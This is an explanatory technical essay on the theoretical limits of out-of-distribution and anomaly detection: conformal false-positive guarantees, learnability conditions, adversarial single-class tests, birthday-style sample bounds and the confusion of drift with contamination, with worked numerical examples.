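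They also changed which image features the classifier needed. On chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, the Mahalanobis distance detected added bright squares better than dark ones. After they darkened the hearts and retrained the classifiers, it detected dark squares better. The AUROC differences between the extremes were modest, about 6% and 4%, but the difficulty of the squares alone does not easily explain the reversal.

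Anthony and colleagues attribute the gap to the Mahalanobis distance giving little weight to deviations along feature directions in which ordinary images already vary widely. In the skin classifier, colour differences between marks tended to lie along such directions. Removing five colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several feature-based detectors on ink marks. However, they found those directions using photographs of colour charts labelled by colour, so the correction relied on examples of a related alternative.

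## Which assumptions make detection possible?

A builder can control the false positive rate without any assumption about Q. The method is to set aside some normal inputs, score them, and see where a new input's score ranks among them. Suppose higher scores are more suspicious and there are n held-out inputs. The *conformal p-value* of a new input is

(1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1),

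and the test flags the input if this value is at most α.

With 99 held-out inputs and α = 0.05, the test flags a new input when at most four held-out scores are at least as high as its own. If the new input also comes from P, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it lands in the top five with probability 0.05. This holds for any P and any score, as long as the builder did not use the held-out inputs to design the score. A small held-out set limits the choice of α. With ten held-out inputs, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.09, so a test at α = 0.05 would never flag anything.

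The 5% false positive rate is an average over all the held-out sets the builder might have drawn, but in practice the builder has only one, as Reehorst and Schniter (2025) point out in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*. With 99 held-out inputs, the actual false positive rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and it exceeds 8% for roughly one set in ten. Reehorst and Schniter therefore use a stricter threshold. To be at least 90% sure that the actual rate is no more than 5%, a builder with 99 held-out inputs can flag a new input only if at most one held-out score is as high as the new input's score. With 10,000 held-out inputs, lowering the p-value threshold from 0.05 to about 0.047 is enough.

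A false positive guarantee does not guarantee any power. A score that ignores the input and returns a random number has the same guarantee. The upper-tail test for N(0,1) can have it too, but almost never flags an input from N(−2,1).

The detection rates of real detectors vary just as widely at a fixed false positive rate. Reehorst and Schniter compared several detectors with CIFAR-10 as P, choosing each threshold on the test images so that the false positive rate was 5%. Their own detector, which combines 24 scores from neural networks, caught 99.3% of SVHN images but only 54.3% of CIFAR-100 images. A Mahalanobis detector caught 4.3% of ImageNet photographs, slightly fewer than the 5% that random flagging would catch.

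The conformal guarantee assumes that future normal inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. A user can check this by computing p-values for more recent inputs known to be normal. If the assumption holds, these p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

### Disjoint supports are not enough

To guarantee power, the builder has to restrict Q. One natural restriction is that P and Q have disjoint supports. A builder who knows P can then flag everything outside P's support, which gives a test with size 0 and power 1. But a builder who has only samples from P does not know exactly where its support ends.

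Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that no algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs for every pair of in-distribution P and out-of-distribution Q with disjoint supports. Their proof places Q in a gap too narrow for the samples to reveal. For example, let P be uniform between 0 and 1, and let P′ be the same distribution with a gap one millionth wide around some value y. If Q always produces y, then P′ and Q have disjoint supports. But a thousand samples from P all fall outside the gap's location with probability 0.999, so an algorithm almost always learns the same detector from P′ as it would from P.

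The gap could be anywhere, so Q is like the output of the sensor stuck at an unknown value. The detector's power, averaged over all y, equals its false positive rate under P, so its guaranteed power is again no better than chance. More samples do not help, because the gap can always be narrower.

Garov and Chaudhuri state the result in terms of expected error. If a share s of the inputs comes from Q, the expected error is at least s(1 − s) for some pair. When s is one half, this bound is 0.25, but the averaging argument gives a stronger bound of 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss.

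### What it means for detection to be learnable

For each pair in this example, a perfect detector exists, but no algorithm can reliably find it from samples of P. Learning theory studies the problem of finding a detector from samples. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and colleagues' extension of their 2022 conference paper, adapts the standard notion of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning to this problem.

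The definition uses a set of detectors an algorithm can choose from and a set of pairs (P, Q) it may face. For each pair, the algorithm's *regret* is the error of the detector it chose minus the lowest error any detector in the set achieves. Detection is learnable if there is one algorithm, trained on n samples from P, whose expected regret falls to zero as n grows, at a rate that holds for every pair. Since nobody knows the share s of out-of-distribution inputs in advance, this must also hold for every s.

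Fang and colleagues prove that learnability requires, for every pair and every s,

lowest error = (1 − s) × lowest false positive rate + s × lowest miss rate.

The right-hand side uses the best detector for each kind of error separately, so the two sides are equal only if one detector can come arbitrarily close to both minimums.

The condition fails for N(0,1) and N(2,1). The right-hand side is 0, because flagging nothing gives no false positives and flagging everything gives no misses. But the two distributions overlap, so some error is unavoidable. The best threshold depends on s, and samples from P give no information about s, although unlabelled test inputs might.

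Detection is not learnable here, yet flagging inputs above 1.645 still has size 0.05 and power 0.64, whatever the share. Detection is learnable if the set contains only a detector that accepts everything, because the algorithm always picks the best one available, even though that detector is useless. Learnability measures how close an algorithm gets to the best detector in the set, not how good that detector is. The limits on power for a known P apply to any detector, however the builder found it.

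Using the AUROC removes the dependence on s but leads to a similar condition. For a fixed P, the condition requires the best AUROC against a mixture of two alternatives to equal the weighted average of the best AUROCs against each. The best AUROC is 0.92 against either N(2,1) or N(−2,1) alone, but the two alternatives need opposite rankings of the inputs. Against an equal mixture of them, the best AUROC is 0.86 rather than the 0.92 the condition requires.

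### When learning fails and when it succeeds

If any pair (P, Q) is allowed, detection is not learnable when the set of detectors contains two that disagree on some input. If P and Q have disjoint supports, learnability depends partly on the set's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that its detectors can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is normally enough to learn a classifier from labelled examples of both classes, but Fang and colleagues show that it is not enough here if every input is flagged by some detector in the set and there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept.

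In their 2022 paper, they conjectured that a finite VC dimension would be enough if some detector in the set came close to both minimums for every pair. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this with the narrow-gap example. Their set, which has VC dimension 1, consists of the detectors that accept every value from 0 to 1 except one. Samples from P do not reveal the missing value, although a single labelled example from Q would.

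Learning succeeds with disjoint supports if the number of possible inputs is finite and the set contains almost every possible detector. The algorithm can accept the inputs it has seen and flag the rest. For the machine that prints numbers from 1 to 100, this rule has power 1 against every Q with disjoint support. After 1,000 samples, its expected false positive rate is at most 3.7%, even if some numbers are much more common than others.

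This maximum is roughly N/(2.7n) for N possible inputs and n samples. Digital images also form a finite set, but that set is far too large for the theorem to give a useful guarantee.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is also learnable when the densities are restricted. Their proof assumes that an equal mixture of P and Q has density between 1/b and b throughout a region of finite volume, for some known b. It also assumes that the set of detectors is not too complex and contains a perfect detector for every pair of P and Q. The upper limit prevents Q from being concentrated in a very narrow gap, and the lower limit ensures that P has no sparse areas that samples rarely reach. But the lower limit also requires Q to cover all of the region that P leaves empty. If P is CIFAR-10 photographs and Q is images of house numbers, for example, Q covers only a small part of the space of other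 images.

The in-distribution may also be known to come from a finite list. On a bounded input space, detection is then learnable exactly when, for each P on the list, a single detector comes close to both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest miss rate against every Q that may accompany P. More samples help the algorithm identify P, but the condition already rules out alternatives that would require different detectors for the same P.

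### Gaps, smooth densities and convex supports

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of success. Detection is *uniformly* learnable if a builder can calculate in advance a sample size that is enough for every pair in the set. It is *non-uniformly* learnable if an algorithm always stops and meets its target, but the number of samples it needs depends on P and has no upper limit that holds for every P. The table gives their results for inputs with two or more dimensions. The diameter of a support is the largest distance between two of its points.

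| Assumption added to disjoint supports | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | If P's diameter has a known limit |
| P or Q has a Hölder-continuous density | Yes | If P's diameter has a known limit |
| P has a convex support | No | No |
| P has a convex support and a density | Yes | No, even with a known limit |

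Their algorithm for supports more than τ apart is close to a nearest-neighbour detector:

1. Choose the highest acceptable false positive rate and the confidence required.
2. Calculate the number of samples needed, and draw them from P.
3. For each new input, find the distance to the nearest sample.
4. Accept the input if this distance is at most τ, and flag it otherwise.

The detector never misses an input from Q, because those inputs are all more than τ away from every sample. To bound the false positive rate, the proof divides the region that contains P into cells of diameter τ. Once a sample lands in a cell, the detector accepts every input in that cell.

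Suppose P lies between 0 and 1 and τ is 0.1, so there are ten cells. The builder wants a false positive rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. Cells that each hold less than 0.5% of P's probability can together add at most 5% to the false positive rate, even if they all stay empty. After 1,060 samples, each remaining cell has a probability below 0.005 of still being empty, so the chance that any of them is still empty is below 5%.

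The number of cells grows very quickly with dimension. With the same τ, a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 has about 10¹⁵ cells, and the same calculation gives a requirement of nearly 10¹⁸ samples. This is a worst case, and far fewer samples are enough if P is concentrated in few cells.

If the diameter of P has no known limit, the algorithm first estimates how far P extends. About 150 samples are enough to find a ball that contains 97.5% of P with 97.5% confidence, in any number of dimensions. The algorithm then covers the ball with cells as before. The number of additional samples the algorithm needs depends on the ball's size, so the builder cannot know the total in advance.

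A *Hölder-continuous* density can replace the gap. It satisfies

|q(x) − q(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ

for known constants C and γ, so it cannot jump. Since q is zero on the support of P, it must still be small nearby. For example, if C and γ are both 1 and inputs are single numbers, at most 0.0001 of Q's probability lies within 0.01 of any sample from P. The detector can therefore accept small regions around the samples while accepting little of Q. If P has the smooth density instead, little of P lies near Q, and the detector accepts only regions where many samples have landed. Many common densities are smooth in this sense, but disjointness can still rule them out, as it does for a normal P, whose support leaves no room for Q.

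If the support of P is convex, every point between two normal inputs is also in the support, so the detector can accept the *convex hull* of the samples, the smallest convex region that contains them, without accepting any input from Q. In one dimension, the hull is the range from the lowest sample to the highest. For a continuous P, a new normal input falls outside the range of n samples with probability 2/(n + 1), or 2% for 99 samples.

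In two dimensions this can fail badly. Suppose 99% of P's probability lies on the edge of a disc and 1% inside. The hull of any finite sample touches the edge only at the sampled points, so the detector flags at least 99% of new normal inputs. Requiring P to have a density rules this out, because the edge has no area. But P could still concentrate in an arbitrarily thin ring, so no fixed sample size is enough for every such P.

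### What normal data can confirm

Disjoint supports, the distance τ and a smooth density for Q are all assumptions about Q, so normal data contain no evidence about them. Assumptions about P alone are easier to examine, but samples can usually provide evidence only against them. For example, no number of samples can prove a proposed limit on the diameter, though two samples farther apart than the limit would disprove it. The instrument that records the data often sets such a limit, as when pixel values must lie between 0 and 255, which bounds the distance between any two images.

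Convexity and smoothness are harder to confirm, because a gap or spike in P can always be too narrow for the samples to reveal. However, a wide empty space between two clusters makes a convex support implausible. A convex support is also implausible for photographs, because the average of two pictures looks like a double exposure, which few people would call a normal photograph.

A user can make the distance assumption more concrete by scoring each input by its distance to the nearest training sample and using conformal p-values to set a threshold r. The detector then catches every input farther than r from the training data. Normal data determine r, but the user has to judge whether realistic faults would be that far away.

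### A game against an adversary

*Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2006) assumes that the builder knows P exactly and so doesn't have to learn it. The paper treats detection as a game with finitely many possible inputs. The builder chooses the probability of flagging each input, keeping the size at or below α. An adversary who knows P and these probabilities then chooses Q to minimize the power.

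If the adversary can choose any Q, a deterministic test has power 0, and random flagging is again the best the builder can do. El-Yaniv and Nisenson therefore require

KL(Q,P) ≥ Λ,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio under Q, here measured in bits. If Q always produces the same input, and that input has probability p under P, the divergence is log₂(1/p). The constraint therefore stops the adversary from sending only common inputs. The reverse divergence, KL(P,Q), would be no real constraint, because the adversary can make it as large as necessary by almost never sending one of P's inputs.

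Suppose a computer user types one common command 90% of the time and each of ten rare commands 1% of the time. An intruder must differ from this pattern by at least 2.4 bits, and the builder allows a false positive rate of 5%.

A deterministic test cannot flag the common command, because its false positive rate would then be at least 90%, but it can flag five of the ten rare ones. If the intruder always types the same one of the other five, the test has power 0, even though the intruder's distribution diverges from normal use by 6.6 bits.

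A randomised test can instead flag each of the ten rare commands with probability 0.5, which also has size 0.05. The intruder would like to type only the common command, but its divergence is too low. Typing the common command half the time and a single rare command the other half gives

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) ≈ 2.4 bits,

which just meets the constraint. The test catches this intruder with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no permitted Q does better against it. This is also the best guarantee available to the builder.

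The advantage of randomising depends on P. If there were only five rare commands, each with probability 1%, a deterministic test could flag them all. Its guaranteed power would be 0.51, and randomising would not improve it.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that the adversary never needs more than two inputs, one rare and one common, so the builder can find the best randomised test by solving a linear program. They also prove that the best deterministic test flags the least probable inputs until it has used up α. This justifies the low-density rule, but only among deterministic tests and only for certain families of alternatives, including this one. In experiments with randomly generated distributions over 50 inputs, both kinds of test did badly when Λ was small. The randomised test had a clearly lower miss rate until Λ became large.

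El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010) extended the analysis to other measures of distance, such as squared Euclidean distance, in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*. They also gave an example where requiring Q to be far from P does not help. Under P, sixteen inputs have probability 0.05 each and a seventeenth has probability 0.2. With α = 0.2 and Λ = 3 bits, the best guaranteed power is 0.2, the same as for random flagging.

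This is because the adversary can imitate P's overall split between rare and common inputs. It picks one of the sixteen rare inputs and sends it 80% of the time, and sends the common input 20% of the time, which gives a divergence of 3.2 bits. Mixing the sixteen such alternatives equally, one for each rare input, gives P, so by the convex-hull theorem no test can guarantee power above its size. In the example with ten rare commands, the same imitation has a divergence of only 0.33 bits, so the 2.4-bit constraint rules it out.

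Normal data are enough to estimate P and calculate the guaranteed power for any Λ, but not to determine which Λ is realistic. El-Yaniv and Nisenson note that the constraint suits an adversary who cannot observe the legitimate user. An intruder who has watched the user is more likely to copy common behaviour, and flagging the least probable inputs may then be the wrong rule. In the ten-command example, an intruder who always types the common command has a divergence of only 0.15 bits, and both tests would miss that intruder every time.

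## Do more samples remove the limit?

A second input from the same source can greatly increase the power a test can guarantee. In the 100-cell example, P is uniform over 100 numbers, and a faulty machine prints the same unknown number every time. With one printed number, no test of size 0.05 can guarantee power above 0.05. With two, the builder can flag the pair if the numbers match. Two numbers from P match with probability 0.01, and two from a faulty machine always match, so this test has size 0.01 and power 1 against all 100 alternatives.

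The builder still does not know which number to expect, but seeing two numbers helps. Mixing the 100 alternatives equally gives P for a single number, but for a pair it gives only the 100 matching pairs, while P spreads its probability over all 10,000 pairs. The distance from P to the convex hull of the alternatives, which determines the best guarantee, therefore rises from 0 for single numbers to 0.99 for pairs.

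This gain requires both inputs to come from the same source, which is often an unsafe assumption for a detector in front of a classifier. The test must also compare the inputs themselves, not only their values of log p. In the earlier two-dimensional Gaussian example, log p has the same distribution under P and under the reflected alternative Q, so even a thousand values of log p can't distinguish P from Q. The signs of the coordinates are far more informative, because five points in a row each have two coordinates of the same sign with probability 1/32 under P and probability 1 under Q.

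### The birthday argument

A stuck machine repeats itself immediately, but samples from an alternative that covers more inputs take longer to repeat. Suppose P is uniform over a million numbers, and Q is uniform over half of them. If the builder knows which half, five samples are enough to tell P from Q, because all five fall in that half with probability 1/32 under P and 1 under Q. If Q could be uniform over any half, the samples don't help until a number repeats.

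When all values are equally likely, it takes roughly the square root of the number of values in samples to see the first repeat. For example, in a group of 23 people, the probability that at least two share a birthday is about one half, even though there are 365 possible birthdays.

To turn this into a limit on power, draw a list of M inputs from P and let Q be uniform over the list. Taking N samples from Q means picking N positions on the list at random. If the positions are all different, the samples are N independent draws from P, and a test of size α flags them with probability α. The test can do better only when a position repeats. If that happens with probability r, the power averaged over all possible lists is at most

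α + (1 − α) r, where r ≤ N(N − 1)/(2M).

For at least one list, the test's power is no higher than this average. With a list of a million inputs and 100 samples, r is at most 0.005, so a test of size 0.05 cannot guarantee power above 0.055. With 1,000 samples, the limit on guaranteed power is 0.42.

Once repeats are common, a test can count matching pairs. The table shows the power of this test when P is uniform over a million numbers and Q is uniform over an unknown half of them.

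| Samples | Expected matching pairs under P | Expected matching pairs under Q | Power at size 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 3,000 | 4.5 | 9 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 100 | above 0.999 |

At 10,000 samples the test is almost perfect, although the samples cover only about 1% of the possible numbers. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) proves that, when P is uniform, this test needs at most a constant factor more samples than the best possible test. The intuition, given in *Generalized Uniformity Testing* (2017), is that matches are almost the only evidence a test can use when the inputs are arbitrary labels with no order or structure.

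### The guarantee for a detector that knows P

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) uses the birthday argument to bound what any detector can guarantee. The theorem concerns samples in general, not just the tampered training data its title refers to. The detector knows P exactly and receives N samples, either all from P or all from an unknown Q whose total variation distance from P is at least 1 − β. The error e is the average of the false positive rate and the miss rate, so guessing gives e = 1/2.

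If there are infinitely many possible inputs, the guaranteed error is 1/2 for every fixed N, even when β is tiny. The list in the birthday argument can then cover only a small part of P and still be so long that N samples almost never repeat a position. More clean samples do not help, because the detector already knows P.

With K possible inputs, the list can have up to βK entries. The false positive rate and the miss rate then add up to at least the probability of no repeat, which leads to

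N ≥ √(L²/4 + (βK − 1)L) − L/2, where L = ln(1/(2e)).

For an error of 0.1, this is roughly 1.27 × √(βK). Pichler and colleagues evaluate the bound for several datasets with β = 0.001, which makes P and Q almost perfectly separable.

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Samples needed for error 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10⁷³⁹⁸ | at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ |
| MNIST (digits) | 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | at least 10⁹⁴² |
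| Adult (census records) | 7 × 10²¹ | at least 10⁹ |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 3 × 10¹³ | at least 10⁵ |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 2 × 10⁶ | at least 10 |

They round the last column down to a power of ten. For Iris, the formula itself gives about 59.

They also prove that detection is possible with enough samples. Their detector compares how often each input appears with its probability under P, and flags the samples if the two distributions are too far apart. It reaches error e if

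N > K² ln(2K/e) / (2(1 − β)²).

For Iris this is about 4 × 10¹³ samples, which leaves a huge gap between the two results. *Hypothesis Testing For Densities and High-Dimensional Multinomials* (Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2017) closes most of this gap by modifying the classical chi-squared test so that very improbable inputs do not dominate its random variation. For a given distance between P and Q, the modified test needs only about √K samples, up to a constant factor, so the birthday bound has the right order of magnitude.

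Very small errors require more data. *Uniformly Powerful Goodness of Fit Tests* (Barron, 1989) divides the inputs into cells and considers alternatives that change the cells' probabilities by a fixed total amount. Errors can shrink exponentially with N for all of these alternatives at once only if the number of cells holding nearly all of P's probability grows at most in proportion to N.

The MNIST figure hardly applies to handwritten digits, because the proof takes P to be uniform over all possible images, nearly all of which look like noise. A more concentrated P is easier to test. The survey *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials* (Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2017) describes results by Valiant and Valiant in which the required sample size depends on P. If P is uniform over s inputs, the sample size grows with √s, however many other inputs exist. This may not help much with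 images, though. The model of house numbers discussed earlier suggested that there are at most about 2⁶³⁰⁰ typical images, and the square root of that is still around 10⁹⁴⁸.

Pichler and colleagues add that detection is always possible when the total variation distance is exactly 1. This is true if the possible inputs can be listed one by one, since P and Q then have disjoint supports. It fails for continuous inputs. Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1, and Q is uniform over an unknown list of a million values in that range. The distance is 1, but the probability that 100 samples from Q contain a repeat, which would distinguish them from samples from P, is only about 0.005.

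### Alternatives with smooth densities

The random lists are artificial, but ordinary densities can be just as hard to detect. *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) gives an example in which P is uniform between 0 and 1 and the alternatives have densities

qⱼ(x) = 1 + sin(2πjx), for j = 1, 2, 3, and so on.

Each alternative has total variation distance 1/π (about 0.32) from P. As j increases, the waves become so narrow that any fixed region contains almost equal amounts of peak and trough. The power of any test on a fixed number of samples therefore approaches its size.

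Limiting the slope of the density rules out the narrow waves. The slope of qⱼ reaches 2πj, so a limit of 100 allows only the first 15 alternatives. Balakrishnan and Wasserman report that, with such a limit and a uniform P, the smallest detectable distance shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/5), so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many samples. A builder can achieve this rate by dividing the interval into bins and applying a chi-squared test.

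Small batches can be enough in practice because real alternatives often have more structure than random lists or narrow waves. The typicality test described earlier detected every batch of ten house-number images because those images shift the average log-density.

### Power in finitely many directions

Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, quantifies the trade-off for tests with many samples. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether a set of samples came from P. Janssen considers alternatives that differ from P in some direction h, by an amount t/√N. For a uniform P and large N, such an alternative has a density close to

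1 + t h(x)/√N,

where h averages 0 and its square averages 1. The sine waves above, scaled by √2, are examples of h. Because the difference shrinks as N grows, the best test for a known direction has the same power at every sample size. With t = 2 and size 0.05, that power is 0.64, the same as for N(0,1) against N(2,1).

Two directions are orthogonal if their product averages 0, as is the case for sine waves with different values of j. For any set of orthogonal directions with t no larger than T, Janssen proves that every test of size α satisfies

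(power₁ − α)² + (power₂ − α)² + … ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(T²) − 1).

For α = 0.05 and T = 2, the right-hand side is 2.55, so a test can reach power 0.64 in at most seven orthogonal directions, and power 0.15 in at most 254. There are infinitely many orthogonal directions, so the power is close to 0.05 in nearly all of them. These numbers do not depend on N.

The proof resembles the one for the power identity but uses variances instead of averages. Let f be the probability that the test flags a given set of samples. Under P, f has mean α and lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most α(1 − α). The power exceeds α by the covariance between f and the likelihood ratio. Likelihood ratios for orthogonal directions are uncorrelated, and each has variance exp(t²) − 1. A function with limited variance cannot have a large covariance with many uncorrelated quantities, which gives the inequality.

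The limit also matters in finite dimensions. Suppose there are 100 independent N(0,1) features and the alternative raises one unknown feature by 2. By the inequality, no test of size 0.05 can guarantee power above 0.21. A test of the same size that flags an input when any feature is too high has power 0.14.

*Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* (Janssen, 2003) considers tests that maximize the worst-case power over d dimensions. The distance at which such a test reaches a given power grows like d^(1/4). Detectable distances shrink like 1/√N, so to keep the distance fixed, the number of samples N must grow roughly like √d, the same square root as in the birthday argument.

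Many tests are meant to detect every alternative, but each is more sensitive to some alternatives than to others. Janssen notes that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the most common, is mainly sensitive to changes in the median. *On the Lack of Power of Omnibus Specification Tests* (Escanciano, 2009) finds the same limitation in general-purpose tests of regression models. More recently, *A powerful goodness-of-fit test using the probability integral transform of order statistics* (2025) compared a new test with common tests on alternatives where the common tests tend to be weak. The new test had the lowest power on one distribution fairly close to uniform, although the differences were small.

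### Every fixed alternative, but not all at once

Against any fixed alternative, the power of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, a property that *Goodness-of-fit tests for distribution models* calls consistency. This is compatible with Janssen's theorem because the required number of samples depends on the alternative, and no number is enough for all alternatives.

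For every sample size N, some sine wave is too narrow for the test to detect. The test measures the largest gap between the share of samples below a value and the probability under P of falling below that value. At size 0.05, it flags gaps above about 1.36/√N. For the alternative qⱼ, the true gap is at most 1/(πj). It reaches the threshold at around 18 samples for j = 1, 1,800 for j = 10, and 180,000 for j = 100, even though all three alternatives are equally far from P.

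A builder who knew j would need the same number of samples for every wave, because multiplying each input by j and keeping only the part after the decimal point leaves P uniform and turns qⱼ into q₁. High j therefore requires extra samples only because the builder doesn't know the alternative.

In Janssen's theorem, the alternatives move closer to P as N grows. For a fixed alternative, t grows with √N, so the limit exp(T²) soon becomes too large to restrict anything. *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy* (2025) proves that, under suitable conditions, the power of a newer family of tests approaches 1 against a fixed alternative but stays equal to the size in some directions when the difference from P shrinks like 1/√N.

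### Learning Q from unlabelled inputs

A detector in use usually receives a stream of inputs in which a share π comes from Q and the rest from P, without labels. Scott and Blanchard showed how such a stream can reveal which region to flag. Its density is (1 − π)p(x) + πq(x), and dividing by p(x) gives

(1 − π) + π × q(x)/p(x).

If π is above 0, this ratio ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio. A classifier that learns to separate clean samples from the unlabelled stream therefore approximates the best test for Q, and building it doesn't require knowing Q or π.

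Suppose normal readings follow N(0,1), and 10% of the stream comes from failed sensors like the one described earlier. These sensors give readings near zero, which the two-sided test never flags. However, they raise the share of readings between −0.1 and 0.1 from 8% to 17%, which is obvious in a stream of 1,000. The builder can then design a single-input test that flags readings in that interval.

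Scott and Blanchard tested this on standard datasets, treating one class as normal and the other as novel. They compared it with flagging inputs that have low density under an estimate of P.

| Dataset | Share of novelties in the unlabelled data | AUROC, low density | AUROC, with unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Splice | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Waveform | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

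The gain is small for the banana data, where the novelties already lie in low-density regions. It is largest for the splice data, where novelties overlap heavily with normal inputs and the low-density rule does worse than chance.

The method becomes less reliable when outliers are rare. Any shortfall in separating clean samples from the stream can produce a loss of power against Q that is 1/π times as large. If π is 0.01, a shortfall of 0.2 percentage points can reduce power by 20 points. If π is 0, the two distributions are identical and the classifier may flag any region. Scott and Blanchard suggest adding a few uniformly distributed points to the stream so that the method defaults to the low-density rule, which again assumes a uniform Q.

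The stream also gives a lower limit on π. For any region,

π ≥ (share of the stream in the region − share of P) / (1 − share of P).

In the sensor example, this gives (0.17 − 0.08)/0.92, or about 0.10, the true value. The best region does not always recover π exactly. If part of Q has the same distribution as P, no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish that part from normal inputs.

The birthday argument still applies to unlabelled data. If Q is uniform over a long enough random list, no entry appears twice in the stream, and the next input doesn't repeat an entry from it, so the stream provides no useful information about Q. Pichler and colleagues prove a similar bound for a detector that receives a possibly contaminated sample and must then classify one more input. Scott and Blanchard's finite-sample guarantee avoids this problem because their method chooses the rejection region from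 a set of limited complexity, which excludes arbitrary lists.

### Drift or outliers?

Scott and Blanchard assume that normal inputs in the stream still follow the same P as the clean samples. If P can change, an unusual stream could mean either that P has changed or that the stream contains out-of-distribution inputs. Balachandran (2026) proves in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* that unlabelled data is not always enough to tell which.

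Suppose higher scores are more suspicious, and normal inputs originally exceed a threshold τ with probability α. Let Q be P restricted to inputs with scores above τ. Now consider two cases:

- Under contamination, normal inputs still follow P, but a share π of the stream comes from Q.
- Under drift, the stream contains no outliers, but normal inputs now follow (1 − π)P + πQ.

The stream has exactly the same distribution in both cases, and so do the old clean samples. A procedure without labels must therefore choose its rule the same way in both, however much data it receives.

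Suppose the rule flags a share t of the inputs from Q, so its power under contamination is t. Because Q is the top α of P, the rule also flags at least αt of the inputs from P. Under drift, its false positive rate is then at least

(1 − π)αt + πt = t × [π + α(1 − π)].

If this must not exceed α, the power under contamination can be at most

α / [π + α(1 − π)].

The table gives this ceiling for α = 0.10, along with the false positive rate that drift would cause if the threshold stayed at τ.

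| Share of outliers (π) | False positive rate under drift at the old threshold | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.917 |
| 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.690 |
| 0.10 | 0.190 | 0.526 |

As π approaches 1, the ceiling falls to α, which is chance performance. A builder who knew that P had not changed could leave the threshold at τ and have power 1. Balachandran also shows that the builder can reach the ceiling for this Q by raising the threshold until the detector flags only a share α of the stream.

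The ceiling applies to outliers that resemble the most suspicious normal inputs. If the outliers lie outside the support of P and make up at most a fraction α of the stream, a rule that flags only them has power 1 and keeps the false positive rate at or below α, even if they turn out to be drift.

Balachandran found that drift was a real problem in 96 combinations of models and datasets. Thresholds set on training data to flag 10% of normal inputs flagged 19.4% of them on average. Updating a detector with its own guesses could make it perform worse. Some detectors store the inputs they score as most suspicious and compare later inputs with them. When outliers were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored examples were normal, and the AUROC was 0.163 lower on average than without updates. A repeat with new random seeds gave a drop of 0.114.

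A safer method adjusts only the threshold. Suppose the user assumes that at most 10% of the stream consists of outliers, so at least 90% is normal. If the detector flags the top 9% of the stream, it flags at most 9/90, or 10%, of the normal inputs, even if every flagged input is normal. This bound holds for any Q, apart from a small allowance for sampling error.

Balachandran mostly tested a version that estimates the share of outliers, which requires an extra assumption about how drift and outliers affect the scores. In the 1,695 test runs with substantial drift and at most 10% outliers, the false positive rate never exceeded the 10% target and averaged 4.2%. In the median run, the method caught 67% as many outliers as a threshold set with held-out normal inputs from the drifted distribution. This is close to the ceiling of 0.690, but it does not show that the method is nearly optimal, because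 the tests did not use the theorem's worst-case outliers.

A few labels can distinguish the two cases. At π = 0.05, 14.5% of the stream exceeds the old threshold in both cases. About a third of those inputs are outliers under contamination, and none are under drift. If an expert who can recognise outliers checks ten of those inputs at random, the probability of finding no outliers under contamination is about 1.5%.
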